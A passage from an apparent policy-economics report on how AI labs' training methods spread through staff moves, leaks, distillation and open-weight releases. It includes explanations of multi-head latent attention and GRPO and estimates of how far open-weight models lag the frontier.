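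**Staff mobility.** People who change jobs take knowledge with them, but this was rarely possible in the wartime cases. Even in the peaceful years from 1900 to 1914, only about 1 per cent of scientists in the countries that would soon be at war moved from one future camp to the other. Inventors under secrecy orders risked prison if they disclosed their inventions. Researchers at AI labs can leave for a competitor, and although contracts may forbid them to reveal secrets, they can't forget which experiments failed. Secrecy therefore probably does less harm in AI than the wartime studies would suggest. The evidence from the change in patent law needs less adjustment for mobility, because American engineers could change jobs both before and after the change.

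Large training experiments are so expensive that repeating one may waste far more money than repeating an experiment in many of the fields that patents cover, even if AI labs repeat no larger a share of one another's work. This makes secrecy more harmful among labs that can afford such experiments. The effect on everyone else is less clear. A university without enough chips can't use some published methods, so it gains less from openness than a biologist gained from cheaper mice, but it could still use the many methods that take little compute.

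Wartime secrecy orders could keep an invention off the market, so competitors might not even learn that it was possible. Selling access to an AI model shows rivals what it can do and lets them distil it, so in this respect the wartime estimates of secrecy's effect are probably too high for AI. With ordinary patents, inventors could often sell a product while their application was still secret, and a competitor could buy a machine and take it apart. Nobody can take a chatbot apart in the same way to find out how its developer filtered the training data. For methods that leave so little trace in the product, the benefits that Hegde and colleagues measured may understate what other developers would gain from publication.

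## How quickly do unpublished methods spread anyway?

Businesses seldom keep their research secret for long. In the early 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about their work. He reported in 1985 that rivals typically knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

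Three decades later, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, analysed answers to similar questions from firms in Flanders, Belgium. Of the 423 firms sampled, all of which did research, 65 per cent said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. Leaks took 14.9 months on average, and imitators appeared an average of 19 months after a product's launch. These figures are close to Mansfield's, although one might expect the internet to have sped up leaks and imitation.

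The Flemish timings are shaky, because fewer than 100 firms answered each timing question and many found it hard to give a rough estimate. Firms can't report leaks they never noticed, and the averages leave out secrets that never got out. Hearing about a rival's work is also much quicker than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure the spread of ideas, and finds that published science most often takes 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another.

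The delays calculated from the growth equation apply to labs that learn nothing from one another. If every method reached every rival within 15 months, no lab could be more than 15 months behind what the field knew. That would help small labs most, since a lab with a third of the inputs would be only a year behind even without leaks if inputs triple yearly. But some kinds of knowledge leak much more easily than others, so some methods may take years to reach rivals even if the average is much shorter.

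### Conversation and changes of employer

Engineers at competing companies often help one another. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American steel producers and found that ten of the companies routinely swapped technical know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained another company's workers for free. He had included the eleventh company only because others had named it as an exception.

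Von Hippel explains this with a simple model. Suppose two labs each know one trick that the other lacks. A trick earns a lab R when both labs have it, and an extra ΔR while only one does. If the labs keep quiet, each earns R + ΔR. If they swap, each has both tricks and earns 2R, so swapping pays when R is larger than ΔR. With R at $10 million and ΔR at $4 million, each lab earns $14 million by keeping quiet and $20 million by swapping. If ΔR is $30 million instead, each earns $40 million by keeping quiet and still $20 million by swapping.

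A lab could gain even more by taking the other lab's method and sharing nothing in return, but it would get no help next time. The steel companies expected favours in return and shared little with companies that had nothing to offer.

Under the model, routine fixes would spread easily between AI labs, but the most valuable methods would not. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely but stopped when their companies were competing for an important government contract. Frontier labs are in that kind of competition nearly all the time, because they earn much of their revenue from their newest AI models. Small developers may also learn less from other labs than large ones do, because they have less know-how to trade.

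AI researchers do share some information privately, though. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on Redwood Research's blog about what AI companies' employees know, Buck writes that researchers occasionally tell him what seem to be important company secrets. He also says he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another.

People who change employers take knowledge with them that they couldn't fully pass on in conversation, such as which ideas are worth testing and how to tell when a large training run is going wrong. Rethink Priorities estimated that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of combined experience training language models with billions of parameters. In 2020 few people outside the leading labs could have had this experience, so hiring from those labs was an obvious way to get it.

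### Leaks and theft

Rethink Priorities left staff leaks and espionage out of its study of how GPT-3's methods spread because neither seemed to have played a part up to then. There has since been at least one serious case of theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets. According to the indictment, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The files concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

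Stolen files can contain far more technical detail than an engineer could remember. But the conviction doesn't show that anyone used the files to train a better model, so it is only weak evidence of how far theft spreads methods.

Secrets can also get out by accident. For several years, one of the steel companies von Hippel studied was the only small mill that could roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

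### What a release tells rivals

A released model shows rivals that something is possible, and sometimes gives them clues about how it works. In three well-known cases, rivals took between 4 and 23 months to match or nearly match a new system.

| System | Start of the lag | Who matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Paper, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, a better model | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | Paper, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replication | 23 months |
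| AlphaFold 2 | First release, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, which came close | 7 months |
| o1 | Release, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, among others | 4 months |

GPT-3's method was mostly public, so its two lags show how long imitation takes even without much secrecy. Rethink Priorities found that compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Google and DeepMind had enough of both but lacked an understanding of how useful such a model would be and how predictably performance improves with scale. Of the factors Rethink Priorities identified, publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did the most to speed up the development of similar models.

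Waiting also made replication cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference partly due to Meta's newer chips. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. So a lab that copies a model two years later saves money even if it learns no secrets.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better test of secrecy. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. DeepMind published the exact architecture and training techniques only in July 2021, on the same day the academics published their own paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 per cent, and took roughly half as much compute to train. The outline was therefore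 enough for outsiders to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months, but not to match it.

Those outsiders did not need a frontier lab's budget. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, around a hundredth of what GPT-3 took, so the case provides little evidence about how quickly academics could reconstruct a method that works only in a very large training run.

The lag for o1 depends on whether one counts from its release or from the start of OpenAI's work on it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1. But Buck points out that the project behind o1, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before the release. DeepSeek therefore matched the method at least 14 months after OpenAI had begun working on it, which is close to the delays in the business surveys. R1 may also have needed much less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴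 FLOP, and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in writing before it answers, and two rumours suggest that the most important secret was that this worked. Buck has heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If both are right, a capable lab could go months without using a method that it could build almost as soon as it knew to try.

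Outsiders can also get smaller clues from how models behave. Epoch AI guesses, based on response speed, that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Analysts also compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Some of these comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to text from Google's Gemini, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves. Such clues can reveal a model's rough size or where some of its data came from, but not how its developer filtered the rest.

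### Finding the same thing independently

Rivals can also discover a secret method for themselves. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. It isn't clear whether each company worked them out alone or heard about them from another. Either way, DeepMind's paper was news mainly to people outside those companies.

Rethink Priorities doubts that independent discovery did much to spread models like GPT-3. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, it would have taken another six months (90 per cent interval of one to 18 months) for anyone else to develop a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. Even 18 months is shorter than every delay in public-key cryptography, but GPT-3 extended methods that everyone in the field already knew.

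Even fast rediscovery doesn't make secrecy cheap for the field, because the rival has paid for the same research again.

### Distillation copies what a model can do

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It alleged that they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate technique that labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, places the accusations in a long-running debate about where standard practice becomes fraud.

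When a developer trains a model on the answers of another lab's model, the new model picks up some of the original's abilities. But the developer doesn't learn how the other lab filtered its data, designed its practice tasks or kept a large training run stable.

Distillation can raise the field's average efficiency, but it adds to shared knowledge only where a model's answers reveal something about its training. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for others to build stronger models.

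The time a lab takes to match a rival's model is a poor guide to how fast methods spread, because the lab may have trained on that model's answers. If it catches up in four months partly by doing so, its own methods may still be much more than four months behind.

Distillation can nevertheless be very effective. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train several versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

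| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, second smallest | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest version kept most of R1's ability on these tests, while the smallest lost more than half of it. DeepSeek trained them on only about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges with Claude could have yielded 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange.

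### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Many Chinese and open-weight developers have far less compute than the frontier labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether such developers could make up for a tenfold compute gap by being more efficient. They could find better methods faster than their richer rivals, copy their rivals' methods, or learn from their rivals' models. Each approach helps them catch up only if it improves their efficiency more than it improves that of the labs ahead.

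A shortage of compute pushes developers to look for ways to use less, and it may make them more willing to take risks, since a lab that spends far more on each training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. DeepSeek's inventions include a more efficient form of attention, the step in which a transformer relates the words in a text to one another, and a more efficient method of reinforcement learning.

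Testing ideas takes compute, and some methods help large runs more than small ones. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the gap is about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, produced the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that richer labs are, if anything, more likely to find the next big improvement.

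Rivals can reconstruct a method from very little public information, as AlphaFold 2 and o1 show. Epoch AI doubts that doing so is worth anything like a factor of ten. One study of companies in general found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10 per cent. Market value isn't compute, but the finding suggests that other firms' research helps a firm modestly and doesn't replace its own.

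Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a model with it, which might take three months. If the leading labs' efficiency triples every year, they become about 1.3 times more efficient in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so whatever they learn from others, they still have to run experiments to find out what works.

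Knowledge also flows from small labs to large ones. Frontier labs read the academic literature and can study the methods of open-weight developers. Many researchers have moved from universities to the richest labs, though others have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral. If frontier labs and the rest of the field learn equally from each other, copying speeds up the whole field without narrowing the gap between them. It may even favour the frontier labs, since open-weight developers often disclose their methods in more detail than frontier labs do.

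**Learning from models.** Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three, because a lab that already has the strongest model gains much less from it. The compute savings vary widely by test. On one set of math problems, the distilled Qwen models matched models that had needed at least hundreds of times more pretraining compute, while on GPQA the saving was only several-fold.

Evidence on broader abilities is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models may be several times smaller than the ones they came from, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI infers that distillation might reduce the compute needed for a wide range of tasks a few-fold. A fourfold reduction would shrink a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold.

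Several things limit distillation. Distilled models often do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, especially on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Frontier labs can keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Reasoning well across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training.

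Epoch AI judges overall that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it says that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this. Its analysis is about who can keep up, not how fast the field advances. Copying methods makes labs more efficient even if they never catch up.

### How much do insiders know that outsiders don't?

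Buck estimates how much AI companies keep from outsiders by asking how many months of future public news and rumours he would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a frontier company today. He guesses 2.5 months, similar to the median answer from the company employees he has asked informally.

Buck thinks closed labs have few important algorithmic secrets. Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If closed labs also had much better algorithms, he reasons, the gap should be wider.

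An obvious weakness of this argument, which Buck acknowledges in a note, is that open-weight developers probably rely heavily on distillation, so their models can be closer to the frontier than their methods are. One commenter, who believed that labs had kept many secrets from the public, found the small gap puzzling. The commenter suggested that distillation might contribute more than Buck implies, that the open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. The same commenter thought that far more knowledge flows between the leading labs than from those labs to open-weight developers. Von Hippel's steel companies similarly traded knowledge with companies that could offer some in return.

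Another commenter agreed that companies have little secret knowledge about algorithms but thought Buck understated the gap between open and closed developers. The commenter believed that open developers focus on coding and computer tasks and are further behind elsewhere, and that their test scores benefit more from training data that resembles the test questions. The commenter attributed the closed labs' advantage mostly to compute.

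Other replies questioned whether secret information is the right thing to measure. Employees can run their own experiments on a lab's computers, which teaches them more than reading about someone else's. They may also hear about an idea years before anyone knows whether it works. But people who believe their company already has the answer may ignore good work done elsewhere.

The estimate of 2.5 months covers information that would help Buck make AI safer, not information that would help someone train a better model. He considers companies' methods for making models behave well the most important thing insiders know. A rival developer would probably care more about data and efficiency. If the same figure applied to training methods, and efficiency triples every year, inside knowledge would be worth a compute multiplier of only about 1.3x. A data recipe that took years to refine could easily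 be worth more than that to a lab without an equivalent.

### What slows the spread

Non-compete terms can delay some staff moves by barring employees from joining a competitor for a set period after they leave. Nearly all such terms are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. British courts can enforce them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind is based in London. In a field where efficiency triples every year, a researcher who waits a year to start a new job arrives with methods that need three times as much compute as the best current ones. Knowing which approaches failed may stay useful for longer.

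Labs can also limit what each employee knows. Buck says that AI companies already keep some projects separate, but he thinks an ordinary technical employee still has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and outside researchers lack. An employee who moved to a rival could take much of it there. Stricter separation would reduce the loss, but it would also stop a lab's researchers from learning from one another, so a large company could end up repeating its own experiments.

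Outsiders who work inside a company may also leak its methods. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that firms with more external research consultants on site were more likely to report leaks. This fits the labs' worry that embedded evaluators might carry information to competitors, though research consultants probably see more of a firm's methods than safety evaluators do.

Tighter computer security mainly prevents the theft of files and model weights. It does little to stop researchers from remembering ideas or mentioning them to friends. Rethink Priorities nevertheless urged the leading developers to spend more on security, and it considered delayed publication effective too. It estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine. It says both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly.

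### What hardly spreads at all

An idea that can be stated in a sentence, such as "train the model to reason before it answers", can spread as soon as someone says it or shows that it works, but much of what makes a model efficient is harder to pass on.

Data recipes are hard to copy. A recipe may involve thousands of decisions about sources, filters and proportions, many of which make sense only together with the data itself. Few people could reproduce one from memory, and outsiders can learn little about it from the finished model. Even developers that release their weights often keep their data mixes secret. Buck doesn't think this matters much, but it matters a lot for efficiency if better data accounts for most of the measured gains, as Epoch AI says it may.

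Infrastructure is also hard to copy because it consists of large amounts of code written for particular machines. OpenAI kept GPT-3's training software private, so engineers at the chip company NVIDIA spent time working out how to train models of that size efficiently. They then released their code, which spared other developers from solving the same problem again. Meta, for example, used it to build OPT-175B.

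Records of failed runs may spread least of all. No product contains them, distillation can't recover them, and a researcher who changes jobs remembers only some of them. By Rethink Priorities' rough estimates, OpenAI used about four times as much compute on the whole GPT-3 project as on the final training run. Meta, which was copying a published design, used about three and a half times as much on OPT-175B as on its final run. Meta's project cost far less in total, but it seems to have needed nearly as much trial and error relative to its final run.

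## How much do open-weight developers replace what closed labs no longer publish?

A few developers still release the weights of models that are not far behind the frontier, and some also explain in detail how they built them. Closed labs can read these explanations too, so a good technical report can make the whole field more efficient, though researchers learn much less from the weights alone.

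### What different releases teach

Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture, including the number of layers and the size and arrangement of their parts. But the weights don't show which texts the developer filtered out, or how it scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives equations for the model's design, the chip time that each stage of training took, and comparisons of models trained with and without some of DeepSeek's new methods. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory than the usual 16-bit ones, and says it was the first to show that this works in an extremely large model. Rivals who read the report learn that the method works at that scale, which would otherwise be expensive to find out.

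DeepSeek kept its training dataset private. Its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million also leaves out earlier research and test runs, so readers can't tell how many attempts failed before the final run.

Fully open projects release their training data and code as well as their weights. One example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Outsiders can change one part of its training recipe and train the model again. But Olmo 3's largest version has only 32 billion parameters, and a recipe that works well at that size may not be the best one for a frontier model.

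| | Weights only | Weights and a detailed report | Fully open project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Visible | Visible and explained | Visible and explained |
| Training methods | Hidden | Described | Described, with code |
| Training data | Hidden | Amount and general description | Available |
| Failed experiments | Hidden | A few comparisons | Some |

### A smaller memory of past tokens

One of DeepSeek's best-known methods, multi-head latent attention (MLA), changes how a model stores information about the text it has already processed. A transformer generates one token at a time, and at each step it uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called the key and the value. It compares the new token with the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information to pass on if it is relevant. The model stores keys and values in a KV cache to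 avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with every token.

Attention also runs many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own keys and values. If a model has 128 heads, and each key and value contains 128 numbers, every layer stores 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. Many developers reduce this with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight shared sets, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. But sharing makes the model somewhat worse, according to *Towards Economical Inference* (2025).

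MLA compresses the information instead:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token by a learned matrix, which produces a short list of numbers called a latent vector. In DeepSeek-V2, the first model to use MLA, this list has 512 numbers.
2. It computes a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position in the text.
3. It stores only these 576 numbers per layer and discards the rest.
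4. When it needs the token again, two other learned matrices expand the latent vector into keys and values for all the heads.

The model can avoid most of the work in the last step. Let c be the latent vector, W the matrix that turns it into a key, and q the new token's query, the vector that the model compares with each key. The model needs the dot product of q and the key cW. Since q(cW)ᵀ equals (qWᵀ)cᵀ, it can multiply q by Wᵀ once and compare the result directly with every stored latent vector. *AMLA* (2025) describes the same shortcut for the values.

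DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that for a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V2 needs 8.8 gigabytes and Llama-3.1 405B needs 66.1. MLA doesn't account for the whole difference, because the models also have different numbers of layers. DeepSeek reports that MLA performs about as well as standard attention.

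Multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly makes a finished model more efficient to run, so it contributes little to algorithmic progress as measured by pretraining compute. It probably helps more in reinforcement learning, where the model generates huge numbers of answers during training.

### Two methods for training

DeepSeek-V3 also includes a method that makes training itself more efficient. The model is a mixture of experts, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters process any given token. A router scores each expert, a small network within the model, on how well it suits the token and picks the highest-scoring ones. If the router keeps picking the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle.

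Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score only when choosing which experts to use. After every training step, the training software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

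GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in a project on mathematical reasoning, reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict how well an answer will score. Training then makes answers that score better than predicted more likely and those that score worse less likely. The value model is often as large as the model being trained (*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, 2025), so it takes up a lot of memory.

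GRPO replaces the prediction with an average. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. The training software then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a math problem and two are correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

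Without the value model, the software needs two copies of the language model in memory instead of three. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually needs far more answers per question than other methods, because it scores each answer only against the others in its group.

MLA and GRPO also show why reports matter. Anyone who inspects DeepSeek-V3's weights can see that it uses MLA, because the compression matrices are part of the model, but inspecting a model's weights doesn't show whether it was trained with GRPO. If developers kept releasing weights and stopped publishing reports, other labs could still learn about new architectures, but much less about new training methods.

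### Who uses these methods?

Other developers and researchers have adopted both MLA and GRPO. Moonshot, another Chinese company, used MLA in its Kimi K2 model. *AMLA* adapts MLA to Huawei's Ascend chips, and *Towards Economical Inference* shows how to add it to models built without it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to train models that use software tools to solve math problems.

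It is much harder to find out whether closed labs use these methods, because they rarely describe their architectures or training. Epoch AI expects richer labs to copy open-weight developers but doesn't document a case. Amodei predicted in his 2025 essay that American labs would soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they had not already discovered. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use grouped-query attention rather than MLA, but its best models may differ.

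DeepSeek's reports added to shared knowledge and made other developers more efficient. They may also have sped up progress at the frontier, but only if the closed labs didn't already have equivalent methods.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best general measure of the gap comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier between January 2023 and October 2025. In its latest calculation, they were four months behind from January to May 2026.

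To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day in the period and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because the scores are uncertain, so an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. If the open-weight model's estimate must be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 grows from four months to six.

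How far Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lagged behind closed models depends on the test used. Kimi scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On the estimates alone, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap a great deal, so the more generous test, which allows for that overlap, can give a shorter lag.

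The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

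| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, cyber | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cyber | Results published in July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, assembling furniture from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
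| Epoch AI, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The tests differ, so the estimates don't show that the gap has widened since July. AISI says its results support no conclusions about abilities other than cyber. It also warns that they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

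Epoch AI says its general figure may be too low because closed labs don't always release their best models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

### A steady lag doesn't show that methods are spreading

The gap has stayed short even though the leading closed labs publish little. An open-weight developer can keep it short without learning those labs' methods, so the short gap doesn't prove that the methods spread quickly.

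A developer can seem to keep pace with the leading labs while its methods fall further behind every year, if its training compute grows faster than theirs. Suppose better methods make the leading labs three times more efficient each year and their training compute grows 3.3-fold, so their effective compute grows about tenfold. A developer four months behind then has a little less than half as much effective compute, and it also needs tenfold growth to stay four months behind. If its own methods improve only twofold a year, it can reach tenfold by increasing its training compute fivefold.

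Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed roughly constant, which would help explain the steady lag in capability. For open-weight models, it finds that the gap in training compute has grown.

Open-weight developers can also make up for weaker methods by training on the answers of stronger models, which may be especially important. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, they would explain a saving of only about 1.7x over that period, and the remaining factor of nearly seven must have some other source.

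Distillation could supply much of it, but the comparison is too rough to show how much. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and individual models vary widely in efficiency, even within the same company. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the ten main developers, adjusting for release date and each company's average efficiency, and found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

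Developers can narrow the measured gap by focusing on the abilities that popular tests reward. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed labs, which would explain why their models do worse on private tests. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* described a new Moonshot model as a rival to leading American models on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both claims could have been right, because a developer can match the leaders on popular tests and still be well behind on others.

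### A forecast of growing divergence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that secrecy would leave open developers far behind. He argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that open models were good at the time because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Because the leading labs had since stopped doing so, he expected "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. He predicted that a few American labs would gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much compute, unless their secrets leaked.

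Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods made training about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four. More than two years after his forecast, the measured lags are mostly between three and ten months. The average lag for open-weight models grew by only about a month between Epoch AI's two estimates. The divergence is much smaller than he expected, at least in the capabilities of released models.

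Aschenbrenner's forecast was about methods, however, and the closed labs may have a larger lead in those than in test scores. It also depended on the labs keeping their secrets. He thought their security was so poor that they would probably leak crucial discoveries within two years, so he could take the short gap as a sign that those discoveries had leaked, which makes the forecast hard to test. A gap of several years would have supported his view that secrets matter, but a short one could mean that secrets leaked, that distillation made up for them, or that they were never worth as much as he thought.

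He did expect the labs' most valuable secrets to include new ways of using reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model a little over four months after its release, so in this case keeping the method unpublished gave OpenAI a much shorter lead than he had predicted.

### Will developers keep releasing their models?

Some of the largest open-weight developers have already become less open. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open models were better for privacy, that public scrutiny would make them safer, and that the wider AI community would help Meta improve them. But in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a model that outsiders could use only through an API, although it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

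Meta's reports were especially useful because Meta had so much compute. Its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 11 times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3 did. If only developers with smaller budgets keep publishing, the field will still get new methods, but it will have less evidence about which ones work in very large runs.

Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. It published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Baidu, another Chinese company, had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, partly because of DeepSeek's success.

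Closed American labs sometimes release weights too, but not for their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open-weight model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. That difference is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026.

The supply of strong open-weight models therefore depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released or announced open-weight models in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid growth. Mistral has long been Europe's best-known open-weight developer, but the leading open-weight models in the 2026 cyber tests all came from China.

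These companies have several reasons to release weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that American chip restrictions and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 put pressure on Chinese developers, and that open-weight models soon became central to their response. Open weights also attract customers who want to run a model on their own machines or pay less. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either of two closed Anthropic models.

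But these reasons apply mainly to weights. A customer who wants a cheap model doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. Detailed reports can attract researchers and build a company's reputation, but they also help rivals. A company has more to lose by publishing them once it catches up with the frontier. Google became more secretive once a competitor threatened its business, and successful open-weight developers may do the same.

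### What happens if private progress stops spreading?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* examines whether developers with small budgets can keep up in the long run. It compares a frontier developer, which spends more on training each year, with a follower whose spending stays fixed. The follower's effective compute still grows, because chips become cheaper and methods improve. After t years, the two have:

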